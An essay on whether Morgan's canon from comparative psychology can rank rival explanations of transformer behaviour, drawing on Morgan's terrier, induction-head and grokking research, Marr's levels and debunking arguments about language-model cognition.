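# Ranking Explanations of AI Behaviour: What Makes One Psychological Explanation "Lower" Than Another

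## Morgan's canon and the systems it was not written for

Under Morgan's canon, an observer should not credit an animal with a more advanced mental ability when a less advanced one would account for what the animal did. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) first presented the rule to a congress of experimental psychologists in 1892, according to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds*, and published its best-known form in a textbook two years later. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, still invoke it. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question when one of two competing explanations of a system's behaviour seems grander than the other. But Morgan based his idea of "higher" and "lower" on evolution, and AI systems did not evolve.

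Morgan wrote in 1894 that "in no case may we interpret an action as the outcome of the exercise ..." By "psychical" he meant mental. *Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 2019) prints this beside the 1903 version, in which Morgan wrote of processes instead of faculties and placed them on a "scale of psychological evolution and development". Morgan also added, though people often forget it, that the canon does not rule out the higher interpretation where independent evidence already shows that the animal has the higher process.

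In *Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Steward (2018) reconstructs Morgan's scale as having at least three steps: instinct at the bottom, reason at the top, and between them what Morgan called intelligence, meaning learning from experience without understanding why the learned action works. All three are psychological, so Morgan was not telling anyone to prefer physiology to psychology.

### The dog and the latch

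The standard example is Morgan's own fox terrier, Tony, who learned to open the front gate. The gate swung open by its own weight once the latch was up, so when Tony wanted to go out he put his head under the latch, lifted it and waited. The 1903 edition of Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* gives two possible explanations. Tony may have had a general idea of means and ends and seen that lifting the latch would get him out, which Morgan would call rational. Or, through past success, the sight of that particular spot may have come to prompt that particular movement, without Tony analysing how the latch and gate work together. Morgan would call that intelligent, in his narrow sense. Someone who saw only the finished trick could not tell which explanation was correct.

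Morgan could do better, because he had watched the habit form. At first the dog, Tony, ran up and down the low wall for three or four minutes, pushing his head out between the bars at one place after another. Then by chance he put it under the latch and lifted it. He had already drawn back and begun to look out elsewhere when he noticed the gate moving, and he bolted through. From then on Morgan waited for Tony to lift the latch himself. Tony made fewer useless attempts over time, but he took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to go straight to the right place. Such slow improvement is what one would expect if success was strengthening a habit, whereas understanding how the latch worked should have ended the fumbling sooner.

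Two further observations support the same conclusion. Tony lifted the latch with the back of his head, and Morgan reports in his later book *The Animal Mind* that the dog could not be taught to use his muzzle, even with biscuits. Morgan also threw a rubber ball into a corner so that it bounced to the left, and over a few days Tony learned a short cut to meet it. When Morgan then bounced the ball off the other wall, Tony took the old short cut and needed eleven minutes to find the ball. He never learned to connect the direction of the throw with the direction of the bounce. Morgan later softened his verdict on the gate. He allowed that Tony had the goal of getting out into the road, and denied only that the dog had worked out beforehand how to do it. He also insisted that a single observation, however careful, cannot settle what lies behind an action.

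In Tony's case, then, Morgan relied mainly on the history of the habit and little on the canon. He relied on the canon much more in a case that he knew only from another writer's report. A dog chased a rabbit down a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and lost it in a drain at the far end, until one day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit there. The writer, Andrew Wilson, supposed that the dog had concluded that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought that the rabbit might simply have reminded the dog of the drain, and held that the canon made this reading "imperative". L. T. Hobhouse, another student of animal minds, objected that the dog would run to the drain only if it expected the rabbit to arrive there, and that this expectation was already a judgement. Morgan answered that he had meant that kind of expectation all along. So their dispute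 over which explanation was lower was partly about what to call the same explanation.

### Why Morgan wanted a rule

Much of the evidence offered about animal minds in the 1880s was anecdotal. George Romanes, a younger colleague of Darwin's, had gathered a large collection of anecdotes in *Animal Intelligence* (1882), and Morgan complained that the witnesses mixed what they saw with what they inferred. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich cite his example of an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope that, while knotted, was too short to reach a key. The witness reported that the animal recognised the obstacle to its desires. The witness saw the untying but inferred the recognition, and a second witness might not have made that inference.

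Morgan's deeper worry was that each of us knows only one mind at first hand and has to interpret all others in its terms. For some years this led him to conclude that a science of animal minds was out of reach. By 1894 he was more hopeful, chiefly because experiments on newly hatched chicks had persuaded him that one can learn a good deal by following a behaviour from its beginnings. He never gave up reasoning from the human case, which he thought unavoidable, and he meant the canon to discipline it.

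In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan compares someone studying other minds to an intelligent chronometer studying other timepieces. If it cannot open them, it will assume that they all run on a mainspring, the only mechanism it knows, and will be wrong about clocks that run on weights. If it can open them, it may fairly infer a similar psychology in those with works much like its own, but it declines to give an opinion on the kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum. Morgan applied this reasoning to insects, whose nervous systems differ so much from ours that he left them out of his book's account of mental states.

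Many later readers have taken the canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. Thomas found that 18 of 32 textbooks on the history of psychology, published between 1991 and 2005, present it this way. Morgan rejected this reading on the page after he stated the rule: "surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth." He granted that it is often simpler to say that an animal reasoned than to trace a long series of accidents and associations. It would also be simpler to suppose that the Grand Canyon opened in one sudden rift, but geologists accept that a river wore it away over ages. He added that the explanation by reasoning is simple only because it assumes a complicated mind in the animal. A short explanation can thus posit a more elaborate process than a long one.

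Morgan based his canon on evolution rather than simplicity. He argued that higher faculties developed out of lower ones, so the higher ones may not yet have appeared in a given animal, and we should not assume them without grounds. Philosophers have mostly thought this argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, and trace it to two assumptions: that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. Given both, an action that the lower faculty already makes possible is no evidence of the advantage the higher one would have needed to evolve. Without some such assumptions, it is hard to see why we should prefer the lower explanation by default.

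### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network, the kind of system behind most of today's AI, is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. It consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and one further number, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero. The weights and the added numbers are the network's parameters. A layer of two units with three inputs each has six weights and two added numbers, so it has eight parameters. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of parameters.

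Engineers start a network's parameters at random values and then train it. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and works out for each parameter whether increasing or decreasing it slightly would reduce the error. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the overall design, but they do not write the method the trained network uses to get its answers, and they usually do not know what it is.

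Most large language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes how much each earlier token matters to every token, and mixes in information from those earlier tokens in proportion. A second step processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In the first and longest stage of training, the error measures how badly the network predicted the next token of existing text. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

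A representation is an internal state of a trained network that stands for something and that later processing uses as standing for it. For example, if a pattern of activity appears whenever the text is in French, and later layers produce French words because of that pattern, then it represents the language of the text. If nothing later in the network used the pattern, it would not be a representation. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit might find the last place where the current word occurred and raise the score of whatever followed it there.

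### A scale without a place for the transformer

Suppose someone gives a language model a story in which Ann puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf while she is away. Asked where Ann will look when she returns, the model answers "the drawer". One explanation is that the model represents what Ann believes separately from where the keys are. Another is that its training text contained many stories with the same plot, and it gives their usual ending. Many people would call the second explanation lower, or say that the model is "merely" matching patterns. A tester could change the set-up, as Morgan did with the ball, so that "the drawer" is no longer the right answer, for example by having Ann watch Ben through a glass door. That may help to show which explanation is true, but it does not show what makes one of them lower.

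Morgan's scale cannot settle which explanation of a transformer's behaviour is lower. A transformer belongs to no species and did not inherit a nervous system from ancestors. Engineers do build new models out of older ones, but these do not form a series in which instinct came first, then intelligence, then reason. Of the two assumptions that Clatterbuck and Sober identify, the second has a rough counterpart, since training favours changes that reduce error and does not favour mechanisms that would not reduce it, though such mechanisms might still arise as by-products. The first seems to have none, because no known law requires a network that can do something "higher" to have the "lower" way of doing it as well. Even among animals, Morgan expected the profile of faculties to be uneven, with a dog surpassing a person in the lowest faculty while falling short in others.

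By Morgan's own reasoning, the transformer looks like an extreme case of the kitchen clock, and caution would be in order. The large difference is that researchers can read every parameter and every intermediate number, change any of them and run the network again, which nobody could do with Tony. They still have to interpret the numbers, but the numbers give them evidence that Morgan never had.

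Saying that the system only multiplies numbers does not help either. That is true of everything a transformer does, whichever explanation of the keys story is correct, so it cannot be used to rank the two. Morgan also intended his rule for choosing between psychological processes, not between a psychological process and arithmetic.

Someone who holds two such explanations and must say which is lower therefore has to begin further back. The first job is to fix the target behaviour, meaning the stated set of inputs and outputs that both explanations have to cover. Next comes writing each rival down exactly enough to compare them, and then choosing a yardstick, any measure that ranks one explanation above the other. Writers disagree about what "higher" and "lower" ought to mean, and the lower explanation is not for that reason the true one. Six yardsticks are worth trying:

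- The number of parameters is a count of the adjustable numbers that each explanation requires.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis plus the data it leaves unexplained.
- A count of posited representations ranks an explanation higher the more internal stand-ins for things it assumes.
- Computational power concerns the least capable kind of abstract machine that could carry out the process in question.
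- Distance from human cognition places a process higher the more closely it resembles the way people do the same task.
- The economy of belief-and-desire talk is a matter of how much one can predict by treating the system as an agent with aims, and at what cost in assumptions, compared with a mechanical description.

Counting representations and counting parameters may rank explanations differently. In the story of the keys, the "mere" explanation could easily use fewer representations but more parameters, since storing the endings of thousands of stories may take more room than keeping track of what one character believes.

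## Choosing a meaning for "higher" and "lower"

Few psychologists who invoke Morgan's canon today accept his ladder of instinct, intelligence and reason. They have given "higher" and "lower" new meanings, not all of which can rank two explanations of what a transformer does. Morgan also wanted his ladder to justify believing the lower explanation until evidence favoured the higher one, and a new meaning may rank explanations without justifying that preference.

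### Mind against mechanism

The behaviourists, psychologists of the early and middle twentieth century who explained behaviour without appeal to inner states, took "higher" to mean cognitive and "lower" to mean non-cognitive. A cognitive explanation appeals to thoughts, beliefs, desires or other internal representations. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, quotes a 1943 textbook that told experimenters to look to the situation, the behaviour and the bodily machinery, with no need to posit a mind. He objects that researchers have to investigate whether other species have cognitive processes and cannot settle it by a rule of method. He adds that scientists often posit unobservable things, and that a mental state can be defined by its causal role, much as physicists define the Higgs boson. Working scientists may no longer read Morgan's Canon as the behaviourists did. The *Open Encyclopedia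 of Cognitive Science* reports that a survey of over 200 comparative psychologists by Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and colleagues (2025) suggests that they do not take the canon to separate associative learning from cognition.

Some philosophers would count non-mental explanations as the lowest. Steward replies that such a canon would let us discard far too many mental explanations. Millions of people leave home each morning to earn money, and a physiologist could describe the nerve signals that move their legs, but nobody thinks this makes the wish to earn money redundant. One could answer that the two accounts explain different things, an intentional act and a set of movements, but with an animal the dispute is often about whether there is an intentional act at all.

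This difficulty is especially severe for a transformer, because its arithmetic accounts for every output. On this reading, the arithmetic would always be the lowest explanation. The reading also doesn't separate the two explanations of the model's response to the story about Ann's keys. In one, the model keeps track of what Ann believes, and in the other, it recognises a familiar plot. Both need internal states that stand for something, so both are cognitive.

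*Morgan's Canon Revisited* (Allen-Hermanson, 2005) interprets Morgan's distinction as an early form of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. For example, two pictures that match in every dot of ink cannot differ in what they depict. Similarly, what a transformer computes from a given input supervenes on its parameters. But facts do not compete with the facts they supervene on, since both hold at once. Whichever explanation of the keys story is true, its truth depends on the parameters, so supervenience cannot rank one explanation below the other. The paper concludes that the canon, in Morgan's version or in later ones, has nothing useful to offer the study of animal cognition.

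### Degrees of sophistication

More often, researchers now rank processes by how sophisticated they are. Fitzpatrick describes the usual order, with reflexes and basic conditioning at the bottom, reasoning about means and ends above them, and thinking about one's own or others' mental states higher still. On Steward's account, a lower process requires us to credit the animal with fewer other abilities, adapts less when something goes wrong, and serves a narrower range of problems. A spider is born able to spin a web, but if the web fails, it is unlikely to think of another way to get food. New Caledonian crows can combine what they have learned about several mechanisms to get food out of one they have never seen. Steward does not rank processes by complexity, because the processes behind an instinct may be extremely complex.

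This reading does work for a transformer. Suppose a model correctly continues a phrase that occurred earlier in the same text. It may have stored the phrase during training, or it may find the last place where the current word occurred and copy what came next. Copying works on any text, even a string of random words absent from the training data, so it is the higher process by Steward's criteria. Yet it may need a much smaller mechanism than storing many phrases does. Steward repeats a similar example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A machine could play tic-tac-toe by memorising all the possible games, but it could play as well by following a few rules, which would take less computing power. If rote play is "lower", then a ranking by sophistication can be the reverse of a ranking by size or computing power.

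Fitzpatrick also warns that people rarely examine an explanation they accept by default. Psychologists treated associative learning as the safe assumption for so long that they seldom asked how much it could explain. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued for years that traditional models of associative learning fail even on standard conditioning experiments. "Pattern matching" could easily become the same kind of default in AI, accepted without anyone specifying which patterns the model stores and how it matches them.

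A narrower version of this reading ranks processes by order. A first-order representation stands for something in the world, and a second-order one stands for another representation. Fitzpatrick quotes Crystal and Foote, who write about experiments in which animals seem to know how certain they are. They argue that one should not credit an animal with a "secondary" representation if habits built on a "primary" one can account for the results. By this standard, explaining the keys story by a state that stands for Ann's belief is higher than explaining it by a state that stands for the usual ending, because a belief is itself a representation.

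It also suggests experiments. Suppose a model says that it is 60 per cent sure of an answer. It may be reading off an internal state that tracks how firmly it has settled on that answer, or it may have learned that questions about obscure rivers go with low figures. Researchers who have located the internal state can change it and see whether the stated figure changes too. They still lack a reason to assume the first-order explanation before they look. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that thinking about one's own thoughts is probably rare in animals, because it is extremely demanding and requires ordinary thinking to be in place already. Fitzpatrick replies that nobody yet knows how rare it is. For a transformer, the claim that second-order thinking is more demanding would need its own evidence, since a second-order state might take up no more of the network than a first-order one.

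### Meanings taken from evolution

In another sense, which Fitzpatrick takes from Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal, the "lower" explanation is the one that requires fewer evolutionary changes. Suppose humans and chimpanzees behave alike in some respect. Evolution had to produce only one mechanism if both species inherited a sophisticated one from a common ancestor, but two if chimpanzees use a less sophisticated one of their own. By this measure the more sophisticated explanation is lower, the reverse of what most people expect from the canon.

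Humans and transformers have no common ancestor that could have passed a mechanism on to both. Among models, counting how many times a trait arose has a modest use, because developers often train one base model further into several products. If five such products share an odd habit, it probably arose once, in the base model. This suggests when the habit arose, but the base model could have acquired it by either a high process or a low one.

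The psychologist Sara Shettleworth calls a process lower if we already know it is widespread among animals. Habituation, or responding less and less to a repeated stimulus, is one example. If most species have a process, the next species studied probably has it too. Fitzpatrick accepts that such background knowledge can count, and that a fruit fly's tiny brain probably can't think about thought. But he denies that this knowledge supports a rule for all species, since a chimpanzee's kinship with us would favour a higher explanation. The encyclopedia's entry on the canon leaves room for a narrower use. Associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish, so in a species known to have it, a researcher may reasonably rule it out before inferring anything more sophisticated.

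Transformers offer a real counterpart here, because researchers can look inside many trained models and count how often they find a given circuit. If nearly every model of a certain design has it, the next one probably does too. But a common circuit can be sophisticated, and even if it is present, it may have played no part in the behaviour that needs explaining.

Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, thinks the mistake was to expect a single scale. Morgan assumed one hierarchy of mental processes with human reason at the top, and Curry blames this assumption, more than the canon itself, for leading psychologists to deny animals sophisticated abilities. Without that assumption, the canon is a "Quaker gun", a log made to look like a cannon. It makes researchers think twice about their first human-like explanation but does not rule it out. Curry's example is the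 piping plover, a bird that seems to feign a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. The obvious explanation is that the bird plans to deceive them, but close observation showed that plovers do this automatically whenever a predator comes near the nest, even when there are no eggs or young in it.

Curry wants researchers to use the canon while staying open to minds that are not like ours. That openness matters a great deal for transformers, which may produce a behaviour by a method that no animal uses. In that case, neither the human-like explanation nor the familiar "lower" one would be true, and a ranking with human reason at the top has no obvious place for the method.

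### Morgan's argument, step by step

None of these meanings gives us a reason to start with the lowest explanation. Morgan's reason was that the higher faculties developed from the lower ones. Steward reports Sober's objection that, even if Morgan was right about the order, the lower faculties may have weakened since, and then they would not be the likelier source of a given action.

Clatterbuck and Sober now find a better argument in Morgan. One can call its two assumptions inclusion (whatever has the higher faculty also has the lower) and advantage (a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new benefit). Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

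1. An animal does something that the lower faculty is enough to produce.
2. By inclusion, the animal has the lower faculty whether or not it has the higher one as well.
3. We should therefore expect the action in either case, and seeing it does not help us tell the two cases apart.
4. By advantage, if the higher faculty evolved, it did so because it made possible something useful that the lower one could not do.
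5. The observed action is not such a thing, so it is no sign that the higher faculty evolved.
6. Evidence for the higher faculty has to come from some other action, one that is out of the lower faculty's reach.

Step 3 means that P(action | lower only) is about equal to P(action | lower and higher), so observing the action barely changes the odds between the two hypotheses. Under inclusion, P(higher) also cannot exceed P(lower), because every animal with the higher faculty has the lower one too.

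This argument gives us grounds for withholding belief in the higher faculty, but none for believing that it is absent. Suppose that 90 of 100 species have both faculties and 10 have only the lower one. The lower faculty is more common, but a species picked at random has a 90% chance of having both. Clatterbuck and Sober mainly aim to show where the argument belongs in Morgan's thought, not to defend it.

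### The order in which abilities appear

Evolution produced some of Morgan's faculties before others. A transformer also acquires some abilities before others, and engineers can observe the order directly by saving copies of the model at intervals during training and examining each one. One could therefore call an ability lower if it appears earlier, which is the closest substitute for Morgan's scale.

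Much of the interest in this order goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. Each attention step in a transformer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each drawing on its own selection of earlier tokens. An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If a text has already mentioned "Marta Lindqvist", a second "Marta" leads the head to raise the score of "Lindqvist". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token's list of numbers. The induction head uses this information to find a token whose predecessor matches the current one. In the standard design, this takes at least two layers.

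Olsson and colleagues followed more than thirty models through training. In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed within a short period early in training. During that period, the models also became markedly better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a passage to predict what comes later. The researchers measured this by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th and 50th tokens of a passage. One-layer models showed no such jump. When the researchers changed the design so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer, one-layer models made the jump too, and two-layer models made it sooner. In small models, switching off individual induction heads also weakened in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

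Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, divided the training of two small transformers into stages. They found the boundaries by estimating the learning coefficient, a measure of a network's effective complexity, and checked what each model could do on either side. The first model, a two-layer attention-only language model, learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then formed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads. The second model had to predict the output for a new input after seeing example pairs of inputs and outputs. It ignored the pairs at first and learned to use them later.

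This resembles Morgan's ladder in that fixed associations between neighbouring words come first and a flexible method that works on unfamiliar material comes later. In the standard design, the induction head also satisfies inclusion, because it cannot work without the previous-token head.

### Does the loss restore Morgan's argument?

Morgan's argument from advantage also seems to carry over, at least in part. Training works by reducing the loss, the measure of error, so one might expect a circuit to form only if it lowers the loss. If a simple circuit already predicts a certain token perfectly, a more sophisticated circuit would not reduce the loss on that token, and a correct prediction there would be no evidence for the more sophisticated circuit.

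However, training favours a circuit for everything it does, not only for the target behaviour. An induction head reduces the loss on any repeated text. When a model completes a famous quotation that also appeared earlier in the conversation, stored memory might be enough, but the induction head is already there and may contribute. Morgan allowed for this in animals by letting independent evidence of a higher process override his canon. A higher process has had many more chances to be useful in a language model, which is trained on vast and varied text. For example, a circuit that tracks who knows what could have lowered the loss on any novel, court report or quarrel in which people knew different things.

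Loss, unlike the opening of a gate, is also a matter of degree. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a simple circuit gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.105. If a second circuit raises the probability to 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.010. The second circuit removes about nine-tenths of the remaining loss even though the simple one was already enough to get the answer right. So even when a simple process accounts for the correct answer, a higher process may still reduce the loss considerably.

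In some cases a circuit forms when there is almost no prediction error left to remove. One example is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training cases. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2023) follows a small transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division. It memorized the training answers first, and the training error was already close to zero when a general method grew alongside them. A penalty on large parameters favoured the general method, which could do the task with smaller parameters than memorization could. The idea of advantage still holds if the penalty counts as part of the loss. But inclusion fails, because training later removed most of the memorizing circuit, much as Sober thought an animal might lose lower faculties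 while keeping higher ones.

The order in which processes appear during training also depends on engineers' design choices. Olsson and colleagues' altered design made induction appear earlier in two-layer models and made it possible in one-layer models, which would otherwise never have had it. If "lower" means "earlier in training", one process could be lower than another in one model and higher in a different model.

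Within a single training run, though, the order in which circuits and behaviours appear can be good evidence. If a model already showed the target behaviour before a circuit existed, that circuit cannot have first produced it. Morgan reasoned similarly about Tony, whose three weeks of fumbling at the gate counted against a sudden understanding of the latch. Such evidence concerns how one particular model came to do something, and it requires saved copies from training, which outsiders seldom have for the largest commercial models.

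### Whether any scale justifies a preference

The canon requires a clear sense in which one process is higher than another, and a justification for generally preferring explanations that use the lower one. Starzak (2017), in *Interpretations without justification*, examines several ways of understanding the scale and several strategies for justifying the preference. He concludes that all of these justifications fail, and argues that the same is true for any scale someone might propose.

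Mercado (2016), in a commentary on the paper, compares such scales to rankings of human beauty. These rankings differ across cultures and generations, but none of them gives grounds for saying that the people at the bottom are better than the people at the top. The argument might apply to every scale. A process's place on a scale is a reason to believe that the process is at work only if its place is linked to how probable it is. The reason is then whatever evidence supports the link, and the preference extends only to the species or models that the evidence covers. Fitzpatrick, following Sober, takes a similar view of simplicity. They think that when an appeal to simplicity seems legitimate in science, simplicity is usually standing in for some other consideration.

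Defenders of the canon can answer that it counters a human bias. Curry argues that people systematically favour human-like explanations, and cites a famous animated film in which viewers attribute mental states to moving triangles. Steward agrees that this bias probably exists, but thinks it is better to ask for evidence than to add a second bias. Karin-D'Arcy, another defender, argues that the canon makes researchers dig deeper and avoid hasty conclusions. Mercado replies that there is so far no evidence of these effects.

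Starzak thinks researchers should choose between explanations by evidential support and explanatory power, as other scientists do. Mercado doubts that this will often settle the choice, because animal experiments usually leave several interpretations possible. The canon leads to unjustified verdicts, he writes, but "empiricism gives rise to deadlocked juries". He also thinks that unsound principles can help a science progress. Romanes's anecdotes, for instance, helped to provoke the experiments of Morgan and Edward Thorndike.

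The deadlock Mercado describes arises because nobody can observe an animal's mental processes. Researchers who have a transformer's parameters can switch off a suspected circuit and see whether the behaviour persists, so they have less need of a default. People who can see only a model's outputs face much the same problem as animal psychologists. They can still say in what respect one explanation is lower than another, as long as they do not treat the ranking as evidence. But they have to state both explanations precisely before they can rank them, and a phrase like "it just matches patterns" is not precise enough.

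## Stating the rival explanations: simple theories and simple mechanisms

Two explanations are rivals only if they explain the same behaviour, so the first step is to define that behaviour. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) defines a behaviour as a rule that takes a model's input and predicts some feature of its output, such as whether the text will fall into a loop of repeated phrases. Defining a behaviour in this way requires choosing both the inputs and the feature. Asking why a model "understands beliefs" specifies neither, so one could instead ask which place the model names in each of a list of stories about Ann's keys.

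Suppose the list has three entries. In the original story, the right answer about Ann is the drawer. If the question is about Ben instead, the right answer is the shelf. In the glass-door version, Ann sees the move, so the right answer about her is also the shelf. The rule "always answer 'the drawer'" is about as short as a rule can be, but it gets only one of the three cases right. If length were the only test, it would beat any account that gets all three right. The rivals therefore need to be equally accurate before anyone compares their simplicity. If they aren't, one can extend the less accurate account, narrow the target behaviour, or penalise each account for its errors, as measures of description length do.

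How closely an explanation must fit is also a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build on Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, adding that one must also choose how to measure precision. Suppose a model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.9. An explanation that predicts that probability accounts for more than one that predicts only the word, so it may reasonably be longer.

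### What people call simple

People call an explanation of an AI system simple for different reasons. They may mean that engineers trained the system in a simple way, that the explanation is short and easy to state (theory simplicity), or that the internal process it describes is simple (mechanism simplicity).

Training is often easy to describe. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They could inspect every weight and still not say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They argue that most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, not the code. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song,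 facts that no short rule yields. They also note that attempts to shrink networks trained on a standard collection of photographs had not readily got below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might one day find compact descriptions of trained networks, and researchers have since found some for particular tasks, such as the method for modular addition that Nanda and colleagues worked out. But short training code is no reason to expect that a trained network has a compact description.

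"It just predicts the next word" describes only part of a language model's training. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, compare the phrase to calling humans "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success. They argue that a simple objective need not produce a simple system. They grant that evolution and next-word prediction differ in important ways, and they do not claim to have shown that language models think. They add that the later stages of training now often make the description false, although most of the data and computing power still went into next-word prediction when they wrote.

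A simple theory can also describe a mechanism that is not simple, as in a variant of Fodor's tic-tac-toe example. A player can avoid ever losing by playing out every possible continuation and picking a move after which the opponent cannot force a win. That strategy takes one sentence to state, but from an empty board it means going through 255,168 games. Lillicrap and Kording's three rules are also unbeatable and take at least as long to state, but they need only a few checks per move. The same one-sentence strategy would also give perfect play at Go, but no computer could carry it out, since Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at around 10<sup>1600</sup>.

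Memorization also separates simple theories from simple mechanisms. "The network stored the answers" is a very short theory, but the store it describes may be enormous. The theory is short partly because it is incomplete, since nobody could reproduce the network's answers from that sentence alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations detailed enough to "run", meaning that a programmer could turn them into working code. If both rivals have to meet this standard, the memorization theory must include the stored answers and loses much of its apparent advantage.

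### Explanations that do not compete

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine works out and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that perform those steps. For example, a pocket calculator adds numbers, works digit by digit with carrying, and performs each step using currents in its transistors. All three descriptions are true of the same calculator, and it would be odd to ask which is lower in Morgan's sense.

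Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Marr's levels to neural networks. Engineers know essentially everything about the implementation level, which includes the network's arithmetic, but they lack an account at the other two levels. "It multiplies matrices" and "it keeps track of what Ann believes" are explanations at different levels, so they are not rivals. A rival to the claim about Ann is "it names the place that comes up first in the story", because the two predict different answers when Ann watches through the glass door.

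At the algorithmic level, explanations can compete even if they agree on every output. A calculator could look up sums in a table instead of carrying digits, and nobody could tell from its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Someone who can see only a model's outputs can test behavioural faithfulness directly, but has at best indirect evidence about explanatory faithfulness.

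Debunking arguments are the best-known attempts to use a low-level description against a psychological one. Their proponents claim that we need not credit a language model with beliefs or reasoning because its training or arithmetic already explains what it does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set two conditions for such an argument. The debunking explanation must compete with the psychological one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. It must also be the better explanation, usually because it posits fewer things.

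Many debunking arguments fail because the mechanism they cite doesn't compete with the psychological explanation. A commuter's nerve signals explain how she moves, but she still travels to work because she wants to earn money. Some philosophers think that physical causes leave beliefs with no causal role, but their argument applies to people as much as to models. Debunking arguments that cite a model's training have a similar weakness. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-word prediction and an exercise in logic, so the fact that a model learned by prediction doesn't settle whether it learned to reason.

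Grzankowski and colleagues accept that explanations do compete in some cases. If a model's training text contained many descriptions of conscious experience, that plausibly fully explains why the model produces such descriptions, and we need not suppose that it has experiences.

Where the explanations do compete, the one from training may well be more parsimonious. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that parsimony decides only between explanations that are otherwise equally good. They argue that these two are not, because an explanation that fits any output is uninformative. Suppose a model passes the Sally-Anne task, a classic test much like the keys story. The explanation that it has a theory of mind, meaning an ability to work out what others think, predicts that it will pass similar tasks, whereas the explanation that it predicts the next word would have fitted just as well if it had failed.

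A debunker could object that the training account does predict that small changes to the story will make the model fail. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, that prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Training on next-word prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and a general ability. This seems right about the bare slogan, but an account of training can include more detail. Someone who knew that the training text was full of stories about moved objects, and that the owner hardly ever watched the move, could predict that the model would pass the original keys story and fail the glass-door version. This account is informative because it includes a claim about what the model learned, but adding that claim means the account is no longer short.

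### The computational trace

The opposite extreme from the slogan is a record of every operation the network carried out on a particular input. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this record, the computational trace, the "straightforward explanation" of the output. The trace always exists, and it amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge the trace against virtues that philosophers have looked for in scientific theories. It does very well on accuracy and gives a complete causal chain, but it does badly on simplicity because it does not compress the network at all. A model with 70 billion parameters carries out roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, so the trace for a 200-token story would list about 14 trillion. The trace also treats every input separately and predicts nothing new, so one would have to run the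 network again for a new story about Ann. Holtzman and colleagues similarly note that a model predicts its own behaviour perfectly, but is a "degenerate" predictor that brings nobody closer to an explanation.

How badly the trace does on simplicity depends on the measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's parsimony (the number of entities it posits), its conciseness (its description length) and its complexity (the length of the shortest program that could generate it). They warn that parsimony is hard to measure because it is often unclear what counts as one entity. The trace, for example, contains only one kind of thing, numbers under arithmetic, but trillions of instances of it. Much of the appeal of "it's only matrix multiplication" may come from counting kinds, though the same explanation does very badly on conciseness.

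They regard virtues such as simplicity as signs of truth, other things being equal. That qualification matters a great deal here, because the trace is certainly true but about as far from simple as an explanation can be. Someone who rejects the trace does so because it is useless for understanding or prediction.

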